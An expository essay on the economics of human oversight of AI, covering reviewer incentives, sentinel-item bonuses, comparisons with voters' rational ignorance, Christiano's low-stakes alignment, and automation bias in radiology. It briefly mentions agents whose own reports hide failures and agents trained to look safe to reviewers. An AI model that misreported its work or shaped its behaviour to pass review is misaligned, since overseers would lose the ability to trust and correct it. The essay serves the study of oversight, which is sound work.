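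To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to pick out candidates whose mathematical ability was above a certain level, and he could check their decisions against the candidates' real test results. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. They practiced with feedback on the first 12 applications, then judged the remaining 32 without feedback. All could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy on top of their hourly wage, which averaged about $40.

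The table gives the results for the last 32 applications, adjusted for differences between the recruiters. It leaves out 19 people who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| More than 99% | 18.8 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent far longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, which fits the prediction. But recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the better AI didn't clearly make people less careful than they would have been without it. It seems more likely that the worse AI gave recruiters extra work, perhaps because they kept having to decide whether to believe it. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they clicked to open more information.

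The evidence that the worse AI led to better decisions is weak. The difference in accuracy, 75.4% versus 74.4%, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale that also took their confidence into account, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is much too strong for the findings on accuracy.

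Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes a more basic objection. If the recruiters had always followed the better AI, they would have been right about 85% of the time, but they were right only 74% of the time. They must have replaced roughly 11 or more correct recommendations with wrong decisions for every 100 applications. More effort would have helped only if it had made them better at telling which recommendations to reject. Collins also points out that Dell'Acqua described the two AIs differently in other ways, for example by telling one group that the AI performed "very well" and the other that it performed "well". He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

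### Why paying for accuracy gets expensive

An employer could try to prevent careless review by paying for correct results. Economists have used a simple model to work out how much this would cost.

The AI gives a wrong output with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. If there is an error, she catches and corrects it with probability q(e), and the effort costs her c(e) in time and trouble. The final output is therefore wrong only if the AI makes an error and she misses it, which happens with probability p × (1 − q(e)). If her employer pays a reward R for every correct output, her expected payoff per item is:

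R × (1 − p × (1 − q(e))) − c(e)

She increases her effort until a little more would cost her as much as it earns. Writing q′(e) and c′(e) for how fast the catch rate and the cost rise with effort, she stops where:

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

Suppose her catch rate equals her effort, so that q(e) = e, and the cost is c(e) = e²/2. The condition then becomes e = pR. If the AI is wrong half as often, the employer has to double the reward to keep her effort the same. The table shows the reward needed to keep her effort at 0.5, so that she catches half of the errors.

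| AI error rate (p) | Reward per correct output (R) | Expected pay per item | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 999,500 |

The reviewer's effort costs her only 0.125 per item in each case, and nearly all of her pay is for outputs that the AI got right without her. If full effort on one item, which costs 0.5, were worth five minutes' wages, a reward of 500 per correct item would be about 83 hours' wages.

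Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a company might respond by delaying advanced AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The last option would be a mistake in the example above. An AI with a 10% error rate and a reviewer who catches half the errors leaves 5% of outputs wrong, compared with 1% for an unreviewed AI with a 1% error rate.

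The summary also recommends AI whose errors fall in predictable places. If an AI with a 1% error rate made all its errors in a recognizable tenth of the items, the error rate within that tenth would be 10%. The employer could then offer a reward of 5 on those items alone, instead of 50 on every item.

### Can a cleverer payment rule solve the problem?

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem extends beyond a fixed reward per correct output to random spot checks, bonuses for a high overall score and bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, keeping effort above a given level costs at least C/p per item, where C is a constant that depends on that level. For any other rule that pays more for more correct outputs, the cost is at least D × log(1/p), where D is a different constant,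 assuming the reviewer values every extra dollar equally. Both minimum costs grow without limit as p approaches zero.

However, 1/p grows much faster than log(1/p). When the error rate p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p becomes 100 times as large, but log(1/p) only triples. The general theorem therefore rules out a permanent ceiling on pay, but it doesn't show that every rule becomes as expensive as the one in the table.

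The number of items also matters. The theorems treat it as fixed, but an employer could judge larger batches as errors become rarer. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% and the reviewer gets 824 if all 1,000 items in a batch are correct, but nothing otherwise. In the example, she would again choose an effort of 0.5, because a single missed error loses her the entire bonus. Her expected pay would be about 0.5 per item instead of 500. But she would lose the bonus on 39% of batches despite her effort, and many people would refuse that gamble. The employer would also have to find out whether all 1,000 outputs were correct, and if that were easy, there would be little need for a reviewer.

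Penalties would be cheaper for the employer than rewards. The theorems apply only when pay can't fall below zero, so they don't cover fines. At an error rate of 0.1%, a fine of 500 for each missed error would motivate the same effort as a reward of 500 for each correct output, yet the reviewer would expect to pay only 0.25 per item. A modest wage could compensate her for that, but the fine is worth about two weeks' wages, and it would have to be ten times larger if the error rate fell to 0.01%. Employers can dismiss people or damage their careers, but they can't increase penalties indefinitely.

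### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a different solution, in which the employer plants cases with a known error, called sentinel items, among the ordinary ones and pays the reviewer a bonus for correcting them. Airports plant images of weapons for a similar purpose. A normal spot check gives the reviewer little reason to work harder, because the AI is right on nearly every item checked. The AI's output on a sentinel item is always wrong, so the reviewer can earn the bonus only by finding the error.

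If a share ρ of items are sentinel items and each carries a bonus b, the condition for her best effort becomes:

ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

With the same catch rate and cost as before, her effort is e = ρb, which doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. If 5% of items are sentinel items (ρ = 0.05) and the bonus is 10 (b = 10), her effort is 0.5 whether the AI is wrong on one item in ten or one in a thousand. She earns the bonus on half of the sentinel items, so the employer expects to pay 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per item. At an error rate of 0.1%, paying for every correct output would cost about 2,000 times as much for the same effort.

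Even at a stable cost per item, review can stop being worthwhile as the AI improves, because the reviewer finds fewer real errors. The bonuses paid for each real error caught rise from 5 at an error rate of 10% to 50 at 1% and 500 at 0.1%. That could still be worth paying to catch an error that might destroy a production database, but not one that would only misspell a heading. The employer also has to pay the reviewer's ordinary wage and the cost of creating the sentinel items.

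Yin and colleagues applied their method to survey answers and protein data, where people label examples with an AI's help. It achieved the same statistical precision as the alternatives for roughly 70% to 80% less money, partly because it also selects which examples to label. However, these tests assumed that reviewers respond to pay exactly as the model predicts, so they don't show whether the method would work with real reviewers.

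### Do people behave like the reviewer in the model?

People's effort depends much less on money than the model assumes. In the worked example, a reward 100 times as large would increase effort 100-fold, or to its maximum if that is lower. When Enke and colleagues offered students a bonus 100 times as large, the students spent only 39% more time on the questions. They also spent about as long on questions without a bonus as on those with the standard one, whereas a reviewer in the model would do nothing without a reward. This second comparison is less reliable because the questions without a bonus always came first.

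Similarly, the recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time still spent about 19 seconds on each application and rejected its advice in about 15% of cases. A reviewer who cared only about her bonus would have followed it almost every time. The model probably underestimates how much work people do out of habit or professional pride, and overestimates how much extra work a bonus would produce.

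It also assumes that someone who makes the maximum effort catches every error. More effort would barely raise the catch rate for errors that a reviewer doesn't know how to recognize, so sentinel bonuses would make reviewers spend more time without adding much protection. If an employer finds that reviewers spend longer on each item after the bonus begins but catch no more sentinel items, the reviewers need training or better information.

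Another assumption is that reviewers know how often the AI is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) is a theoretical study of what happens when they don't. In its model, people who overrate an AI put in too little effort, and over some range of AI capability, a more capable AI can then reduce their combined performance. People who underrate the AI make unnecessary checks, but the combined performance still improves as the AI does.

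Sentinel bonuses are less vulnerable to a reviewer's misjudging how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an employer offers a reward of 50 per correct output because the AI is wrong 1% of the time, but the reviewer believes it is wrong only 0.2% of the time. Her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.1. With a sentinel bonus, her opinion of the AI wouldn't affect her effort, as long as she believed that 5% of the items were planted. The employer can tell her that figure, but it's possible that nobody knows the AI's true error rate on new work.

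The scheme depends most on sentinel items being hard to recognize. If the reviewer could spot all of them at a glance, she would correct each one, collect twice as much in bonuses as before and ignore everything else. Her measured catch rate would be 100%, but she would catch no real errors. Even if she recognized only half the sentinel items, her effort on the remaining items would fall from 0.5 to about 0.26, because fewer of them would carry a bonus.

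Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make sentinel items. An employer can alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce errors that look artificial, or reuse real AI mistakes that someone later corrected. They argue that a reviewer could identify a real mistake only by checking whether the output was right, which is what the employer wants. The argument is convincing for images or documents that people can judge one at a time. The radiologists whose workload secretly included extra mammograms didn't report recognizing any of them. A planted command from an agent is harder to disguise because it has to fit the developer's current task, and an old mistake from another project could stand out immediately. The software would also have to stop the planted command from running if the developer approved it.

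A bonus can also narrow reviewers' attention too much, because planted targets mainly help people find more of the same kind, as in Becker and colleagues' letter searches. An employer who planted only destructive commands might find that reviewers caught them very reliably, but have little idea how many other errors they missed.

The model also leaves out false alarms. This matters little in data labeling, where a reviewer has to supply the right label to earn the bonus. But at a permission prompt, she could earn every bonus by rejecting every command without reading it. With the numbers above, she would earn 0.5 per item for no effort, compared with 0.125 for careful review after subtracting her effort. To make careful review the better choice, the employer would have to deduct at least 0.4 for each harmless command she stopped. Too large a deduction would give her a reason to let a dangerous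 command through when she was unsure about it.

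## How do overseers differ from voters?

Voters also supervise agents, since they choose politicians to act for them and can later remove them. But they decide only every few years, and one vote almost never changes the result. Decisiveness is the probability that one person's decision changes the outcome. It is close to 0 for a voter but close to 1 for a developer who refuses a dangerous command, because her refusal is usually enough to stop it. Economists and political scientists have long studied how low decisiveness affects the care people take.

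### Why a sensible voter may stay ignorant

Downs (1957), in *Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, starts from the rule that gathering information makes sense as long as the expected improvement in the decision is worth the effort. Research helps a voter only if it leads her to support the better party and her vote then decides the election. Downs concludes, in what is known as the theory of rational ignorance, that even a trivial effort usually outweighs the benefit, however much she would lose under the wrong government.

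In Downs's account, voters still pick up some political information without extra effort, for example by talking to colleagues or listening to the radio in the car. Some also have reason to seek more because they enjoy politics, expect a very close election, or want to influence other voters or the government.

Nearly everyone would be better off if most citizens were well informed, because the government would then have to serve their interests to stay in power. But each citizen gets that benefit whether or not she is well informed herself. Governments solve a similar problem with taxes by forcing everyone to pay. Downs argues that they can't force people to be informed, because knowledge is hard to measure, nobody agrees on how much a citizen should have, and enforcement would interfere too much in people's lives. An employer, by contrast, can decide what a reviewer of database commands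 needs to know, test her on it, and give the job to someone else if she fails.

Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, analyzed the decision whether to vote at all. Their approach is usually written as:

R = pB − C + D

R is the voter's overall gain from voting, and she votes if it is positive. Her decisiveness is p, and B is how much better off she would be if her preferred candidate won. C is the time and trouble voting takes. D is what she gets from voting itself, regardless of who wins, such as the satisfaction of doing her duty.

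Without D, few self-interested people would vote in a large election, because pB is tiny. But D can make the explanation circular, since a researcher can always say that anyone who voted must have had a large enough D. Ordeshook (2006) later acknowledged this problem. He recalled that the original article was meant to show that people respond to how close an election is, and admitted that the data on this were weak.

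A sense of duty (D) also explains turnout better than it explains how carefully people vote. A voter can feel that she has done her duty without having read anything about the candidates. Similarly, a reviewer can satisfy a rule that a person must approve every change by pressing "approve" without reading the change.

### How likely is one vote to decide an election?

In an American presidential election, a vote is decisive only if the voter's state is tied without it and the winner needs that state. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplied the probabilities of these two conditions, using forecasts from a week before the 2008 election. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. The chance was highest in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million.

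Estimates of the chance that one vote will decide an election depend on what people know at the time. *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (Neyman, 2024) put the chance at 1 in 3 million for a vote in Pennsylvania. A commenter multiplied a 1 in 306,000 chance of a tie in the state by a 35% chance that the state would then decide the election, and got about 1 in 874,000. Neyman replied that he had also reached about 1 in a million when he repeated his estimate a week before the election, because the race had stayed close. With 99% of Pennsylvania's votes counted, the margin was about 129,000 votes.

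Some scholars have used far smaller probabilities, down to 10⁻⁹⁰. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, consider such figures implausible, partly because over 500 congressional elections in the past century were each decided by fewer than 1,000 votes. The philosopher Toby Ord has derived a lower bound on the chance that a vote is decisive, which Gelman (2024) discusses in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*. If the forecast of the vote share has a single peak, this chance is at least roughly twice the underdog's chance of winning, divided by the number of voters. In a mayoral race with 50,000 voters and an underdog with a 20% chance, that is about 1 in 125,000. The bound is much less useful for a Californian voting for president, because the underdog has almost no chance of winning the state.

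### Can voters afford to be irrational?

The economist Bryan Caplan makes a stronger claim than Downs, called rational irrationality. Gibbons, in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, summarizes it as the view that people lose more than they gain by thinking rationally about politics. An ignorant voter may have no opinion on whether a tariff would help her town, while an irrational voter has a firm opinion, perhaps because it is comforting or her friends share it, and disregards evidence against it. She could lose money if she ran a business on a false belief about tariffs, but she loses almost nothing by voting on it.

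Caplan argues in *Blame the Principals* that voters are also irrational about how they discipline politicians. They could demand bonuses based on approval ratings or long-run results, heavier punishments for abuses that are hard to detect, or high salaries that politicians would lose if they misbehaved. He concludes that bad incentives for politicians are mostly the voters' fault.

The missing reforms alone don't establish that. One voter has no more power to introduce performance pay than to decide an election, so ignorance alone could explain why few people ask for it. Voters may also have good reasons to refuse it, since a politician paid for her approval rating might neglect problems that nobody will notice for ten years. Caplan accepts that better arguments against performance pay may exist.

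Other critics doubt that voters weigh costs and benefits at all. Gibbons cites Jeffrey Friedman, who argues that the odds of casting the deciding vote can't explain why people stay ignorant if they have never thought about those odds. Most people who don't register to vote also don't give those odds as their reason. On this view, people are radically ignorant, meaning they don't know what they are missing. Gibbons thinks both accounts can be true, even of the same person, because people can respond to incentives without consciously calculating.

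He also argues that whether an incentive can overcome ignorance depends mainly on how complex the missing information is. A reward could easily get someone who had never wondered who represents her to find out, but it may not be enough to make her understand the effects of a trade policy. A developer who doesn't realize that a routine-looking command can run a whole script may also be radically ignorant. A bonus might prompt her to look, but, as with the students in Nairobi, it wouldn't give her a skill she lacked.

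### What if voters care about other people?

Edlin and colleagues replace the purely selfish benefit in the voting formula with:

B = B_self + αN × B_soc

N is the number of people the election affects, B_soc is the average benefit to each of them, and α is how much the voter values a dollar for someone else compared with a dollar for herself. As the electorate grows, p shrinks roughly in proportion, but N grows. The two effects cancel out, so a vote can be worth casting in an election of any size.

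In their example, each candidate is expected to get between 47% and 53% of the vote, so the probability p that one vote decides the election is about 1/(0.12n) for n voters. If a third of the population votes and the better candidate is worth $10 to each citizen, one vote is worth $250 to society in expectation. A voter who values other people's dollars at a tenth of her own would value that benefit at $25, so she should vote if it costs her less than that. For a selfish voter in an electorate of one million, even a $10,000 personal benefit from the better candidate winning would make her vote worth less than 10 cents to her in expectation.

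The $250 figure holds only if she knows who the better candidate is. If she has a 55% chance of being right, the expected value falls to $25, because her wrong choices would nearly cancel out her right ones. Research that raised her chance to 75% would add $100 for society, but she would value that gain at only $10, which may not justify many evenings of reading. Concern for others therefore explains why people vote better than it explains how much they know. Gibbons cites a related argument by Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman that the case for voting applies only to a small, well-informed group.

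### Cues in place of knowledge

Voters may not need much knowledge if they can rely on cues, such as party labels or the advice of people they trust. Downs describes party ideologies as a way to avoid comparing the parties on every issue. But cues can mislead, and Gibbons points out that learning which ones are reliable takes much of the effort they were supposed to save.

Reviewers use cues too, including a familiar command name or the agent's own summary of its work. The summary is riskier because the agent under review wrote it. Downs warns that political persuaders can similarly mislead voters without lying, by providing only the facts that favor their side. Voters have no comparable way to test their cues, but an employer can test a cue by planting errors and recording how often reviewers who rely on it miss them.

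### Does better information improve government?

*Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2014) accepts that better-informed voters would choose better if politicians behaved as before, but argues that politicians would change their behavior.

In one of their models, an incumbent is either a moderate, who shares the voter's preferences, or an extremist. If the voter sees only how well off she is, which depends partly on luck, an extremist chooses a policy between the extremist's favorite and the voter's. If the voter sees the policy itself, a compromise would reveal the extremist. An extremist who badly wants re-election therefore copies a moderate completely, which gives the voter a better policy now but makes it harder for the voter to avoid re-electing an extremist. An extremist who cares less about re-election gives up on it and chooses her own favorite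 policy.

Better information can therefore help or hurt voters, depending on how much politicians want to stay in office and how much the future matters. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita don't claim that real democracies would be better off with less-informed voters. Li and Hu (2022), in *Electoral Accountability and Selection with Personalized Information Aggregation*, find that attention also has mixed effects. In their model, partisan voters who pay less attention become worse at judging an incumbent, but they may also disagree with each other more often, which leaves the decision to a centrist voter who may judge better.

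These results matter for AI oversight only if the AI system's behavior responds to how people review it. A coding agent doesn't normally adjust to one developer's habits over an afternoon of tasks, so more careful review should catch more errors. But if its makers train later versions on what reviewers approve, they could produce an agent that is better at looking safe.

### A reviewer and a voter in dollars

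Suppose, for illustration, that a check takes $1 of a reviewer's time, 1 item in 1,000 is wrong, the check catches half of the errors, and a missed error costs $10,000. Each check then saves the organization an expected $5, well above its cost. If the reviewer bears only 1% of the loss, she expects to gain 5 cents from the check and would rather skip it. A voter with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, who would personally gain $5,000 from the right result, expects to gain $0.0005 from voting.

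Reviewers and voters both have too little reason to be careful, but an employer can change the reviewer's share of the loss. If she bore 20% of it, the check would be worth $1 to her, enough to cover her time. A voter would need a personal benefit of $10 million to have an expected gain of $1. Nobody can arrange such a benefit, and doing so would make voting far more corrupt.

The comparison reverses if people care about others. Suppose the reviewer also values other people's dollars at a tenth of her own. Her check is then worth about 55 cents to her, while the vote in Edlin and colleagues' example is worth $25. The vote is worth more because it could affect millions of people, while each check protects the organization from one possible mistake. But the reviewer makes far more decisions, and 50 careful checks would save the organization as much as that one vote is worth to society.

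### Where the comparison breaks down

Overseers and voters differ in more than decisiveness. The table compares a typical voter with someone who reviews an AI agent's commands at work.

| | Voter in a national election | Reviewer of an AI agent's commands |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Around 1 in 60 million for the average American in 2008 | Close to 1, unless someone else also checks the item |
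| Frequency | Every few years | Up to hundreds of times a day |
| Stakes of one decision | Very high for the country if the vote decides, otherwise almost none | Usually low, occasionally severe |
| Feedback | Slow, and nobody sees how the other candidate would have governed | Some errors come to light, and an employer can plant others |
| Accountability | None, because the ballot is secret | An employer can trace approvals to a person |
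| Selection and training | Almost every adult citizen may vote, without a test | An employer can choose and train reviewers |
| Errors by different people | Can cancel out | Rarely cancel out |

The secret ballot removes a reason to be careful, but it also protects voters from anyone who wants to punish them for their choice. Reviewers lack that protection. A manager who can trace a missed error to a reviewer can also see which reviewers keep delaying a release, and may pressure them to approve more.

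The difference in the last row limits the harm that ignorance does in an election. Suppose 10,001 people vote, 2% of them know which candidate is better, and the rest toss a coin. Each vote then has a 51% chance of being right, and the majority chooses the better candidate about 98% of the time. The coin-tossers' votes mostly cancel out, so the few informed voters usually decide the result.

It therefore matters whether Caplan is right that voters are irrational and not merely ignorant. If a popular false belief lowered each voter's chance of being right from 51% to 49%, the majority would choose correctly only about 2% of the time. Adding more voters with the same belief would make a correct choice even less likely.

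A reviewer's random errors don't cancel out the way those of many voters can. If she approves a command that deletes a database and then blocks a harmless one, the second mistake doesn't undo the first. Her employer therefore can't tolerate as much random error as an electorate can.

### Long ballots and frequent elections

American voters often decide dozens of contests on one ballot, so their ballots are a useful test of how people handle many decisions. Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, compared voters who faced the same contest at different positions on the ballot because some had more local issues listed before it. Voters who had more decisions to make before a contest were more likely to skip it or take a shortcut, such as voting for the status quo or the first candidate listed. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without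 this "choice fatigue", abstentions would have fallen by 8%, and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

The contest is the same, so its importance can't explain the difference. Tiredness could, but so could a lack of time. A voter with one evening to prepare has less time for each contest if her ballot is longer, and may skip the later ones because she never read about them. Reviewers at the company whose engineers doubled their output faced a similar shortage of time. Unlike the Swedish nurses, voters can also skip a decision without any effort, which may be why a long ballot affects them more than a long shift affected the nurses.

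Voters pay less attention to some contests than to others. California lists candidates' names using an alphabet drawn at random for each election date, so any systematic advantage of being listed first must come from the position itself. Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, used these draws to measure that advantage in about 23,000 local contests with over 85,000 candidates. Candidates listed first gained 1.5 percentage points on average. The advantage was near zero in races for mayor but as high as 4 points for offices such as school superintendent. The advantage was also more than twice as large for special districts, which provide a single service such as water, as for county offices.

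Firoozi and Carney conclude that voters pay more attention where the office matters more, which gives some reason to hope that reviewers will save their effort for dangerous items. But important offices also get more news coverage, so voters may know more about the candidates without having tried any harder. A reviewer gets no such coverage of the commands she checks, so unless the screen marks the risky ones, she would have to read them all to find out where to concentrate.

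Having more options within one decision can also overload people. In *Less is more*, a survey experiment by Cunow, Desposato and colleagues, people who had to choose among many candidates learned less about them and made more voting errors than people who had only a few. More time may help. PsyPost's *Too many choices at the ballot box* quotes a researcher, Goidel, who noticed that fewer Louisiana voters skipped contests in 2020, when absentee voting was at a record high. Goidel suggests that voting at home, with time and internet access, is less of a burden, but says the cause of the drop is unknown. The pandemic and an unusually heated election may also have played a part.

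Splitting a long ballot across several dates would reduce the number of decisions per visit, but it could also lower turnout. If a school board election takes place on the same day as a presidential one, someone who has come to vote for president can also vote for the school board with little extra effort. On a separate date, voting for the school board takes the full time and effort C, for a smaller benefit B. The voting formula therefore predicts lower turnout, and Edlin and colleagues predict the same for less important elections in general.

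It also predicts that those who still vote will more often be people with a strong personal interest, such as the schools' own employees. A separate election may therefore get more attention from each voter, but from a smaller and less representative group. Frequent elections have the same drawback, because voters incur C each time. An employer can avoid this problem by making review part of the job, but can't guarantee that people who are required to review will concentrate.

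### When several reviewers rely on each other

A reviewer becomes more like a voter when other people check the same items. Her check then matters only if an item is wrong, she catches the error, and everyone else would have missed it.

In the earlier illustration, one careful check saves $5. If a second reviewer independently catches half of the remaining errors, her check saves another $2.50. A third check would save $1.25, and a fourth only 63 cents, less than the $1 it costs. The organization should therefore want three careful reviewers, who together would catch 87.5% of errors.

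An employer that pays two reviewers may get careful checking from only one. Suppose each reviewer bears 30% of the cost of any missed error. A reviewer gains $1.50 from a check if her colleague isn't checking, which is enough to justify the effort, but only 75 cents if her colleague is checking carefully, which isn't, so she skips it. If each wrongly assumes that the other is checking, neither does, and all the errors get through.

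Reviewers who share a task face a small-scale version of the problem Downs described for informed citizens. Everyone benefits when an error is caught, so each reviewer would prefer that someone else do the work. The problem is less severe than in an election, because a reviewer whose only colleague catches half of all errors still determines whether the other half are caught. The problem also partly corrects itself, as it does for turnout in Edlin and colleagues' model. A reviewer who notices that others have become careless has more reason to check carefully, because her own check is now more valuable.

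These results come from a simple model, not from observing reviewers. Real colleagues may feel responsible to each other, or may enjoy finding what the other missed. They may also make the same mistakes, which the calculation leaves out. If a screen doesn't show what a script does, a second person looking at the same screen adds almost nothing. Planted errors would help with motivation, since an employer can score each reviewer on the ones she catches, regardless of what her colleague did.

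### Should the public vote on AI?

Some researchers want the public to help decide how AI systems work. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies points in development where developers could collect the public's preferences and combine them into a decision. These decisions include whether to build a system for a given purpose, which data to use, how to label the data, and what goals to train the system towards. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test any voting method.

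Such votes could give people a say in decisions that a few developers now make for them, and a decision about training can affect every later use of a system. But with millions voting, rational ignorance would again be a problem, and the subjects would be more technical than most ballot questions. Bachmann and colleagues recognize that most of the people affected won't be experts, and suggest public deliberation or representation by groups with technical knowledge.

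A small council would also make each member's vote matter more. If 51 people decide by majority and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, a member has about an 11% chance of casting the deciding vote. That gives her a much better reason to study the question than a voter in a national election has. But a small group may not represent everyone else.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book on AI and democracy, proposes an AI proxy that would learn a citizen's political views, advise her on how to vote and perhaps eventually vote for her. Votes could then be held more often, with hundreds of questions on a ballot. The proxy would ask her only when it was unsure of her position, or as often as she liked. The excerpt warns that a proxy could misrepresent people, favor the company that built it or be hacked, and that citizens might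 lose the habit of forming their own opinions.

A citizen with an AI proxy would be both a voter and an overseer. She would have as many decisions to check as a developer with a busy coding agent, but almost as little reason to check any of them as Downs's voter. She might correct the proxy on questions she cares about and never look at the rest.

Her neglect would matter more than it does in an ordinary election, because the errors might not cancel out. Suppose 10 million people use the same proxy, and on one question it switches 2% of their votes in the same direction. That moves 200,000 votes to the other side and changes the margin by 400,000, about three times the presidential margin in Pennsylvania in 2024. No single user would have much reason to look for the mistake, so someone would have to audit the proxy's votes across many users.

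## When should the review take place, and how long does it need?

An audit of an AI proxy's votes can correct an election only if someone runs it before officials declare a winner. After that, it can only help fix the proxy for the next election. Most oversight involves the same trade-off, because a later review usually gives the reviewer more information but less chance to prevent harm.

### Before, during and after

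A reviewer who decides before an action can prevent all the harm, but she has to predict what the action will do. That is hard when the prompt shows a command but not the script it runs. If she reviews the action afterwards, she can see which files changed, but she can only repair the damage and change the rule that allowed it.

A reviewer who watches an action can stop whatever hasn't happened yet, if she notices in time. She may have minutes to interrupt the deletion of a large folder, but less than a second to stop an email from being sent. EDPS describes how this kind of oversight failed in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, who was there to take over in an emergency, was watching a television show on her phone.

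*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people have to supervise agents during the work because checking the output misses side effects such as a deleted file, and an agent's own report may hide a failure. This is a good argument against checking only the output, but a complete log could also reveal the deleted file afterwards. The paper also points out that agents produce steps faster than people can review them, which makes constant watching unrealistic.

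A review can come early enough to prevent one harm but too late to prevent another. EDPS gives the example of a system that picks out people for arrest. An officer who examines the case and releases an innocent suspect has prevented a wrongful charge, but not the arrest.

### When is later correction enough?

In *low stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so we care only about the AI's average behavior over a long time. If the AI starts behaving badly, its developers can collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. He contrasts this with catastrophes, where a few decisions can do lasting damage before anyone can respond.

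His formal definition uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that a single decision can cost. The second, k, is the delay before the AI can learn from a decision, counted in further decisions. The product ρk is therefore the most damage the AI can do before retraining takes effect. Over T decisions, the goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned AI, within a constant multiple of:

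ρ × k × √T

If T grows 100-fold, √T grows only 10-fold, so the permitted loss per decision falls to a tenth of what it was. But this guarantee is of little use unless ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

The two quantities Christiano used in writing about retraining are also useful for a person who reviews an agent's log. Suppose the agent makes 300 edits between reviews and a bad edit costs at most $20 to fix. The loss between reviews can't exceed $6,000, and if 1% of the edits are bad, it is at most about $60. Reviewing twice as often would halve both figures. But if a single action could cost $2 million, even a review after every action would come too late.

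A file edit is usually low-stakes. If a developer's software keeps the old version and no customer uses the new one yet, she loses little by waiting until the afternoon to read the diff. The same edit is riskier if her company publishes every change automatically.

Deleting a database is high-stakes if no copy exists, because a later review can't bring the data back. If the company copies the database every hour and has tested that it can restore it, it loses at most an hour of data and has some downtime. The stakes depend on the backups as much as on the command, and also on whether the agent can delete those backups. Christiano similarly considers a setting low-stakes only if AI systems can't quickly corrupt the process that would correct them.

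A benefit decision can look low-stakes to the agency because it can pay the money later, but by then a claimant who was wrongly refused may have lost her home. Correction can also take a very long time. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and differences often led to debt notices. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but according to EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. Refunds could not undo the time people had spent living with a false debt.

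Checking a sample of decisions afterwards works much better for the file edits than for the benefit decisions. A sample can show that a system makes too many mistakes, but EDPS notes that it doesn't help the people whose cases were left out. An agency could lower the stakes by continuing to pay until a claimant has had time to object, so that the review would still follow the decision but come before the harm.

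Even a low-stakes setting isn't necessarily safe. Christiano imagines a world in which every big change takes thousands of tiny steps. Things could still go badly wrong there if people couldn't understand the steps, because they can correct an error later only if they recognize it.

### Should the person or the AI answer first?

Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring that found people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own.

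An experiment shows that an AI's answer can strongly influence radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

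| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions clearly misled even experts. But the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% overstates the harm of using an AI, because it compares wrong suggestions with correct ones, which probably helped the radiologists. They never rated images without suggestions, so their accuracy alone is unknown. If the inexperienced group would have been right 65% of the time alone, an AI would improve their overall accuracy as long as it was wrong in fewer than about a quarter of cases and they relied on it to the same extent.

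*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without an AI's marks. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. This is weak evidence that experience protects readers from being misled by the AI, because the groups were tiny and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were often misled.

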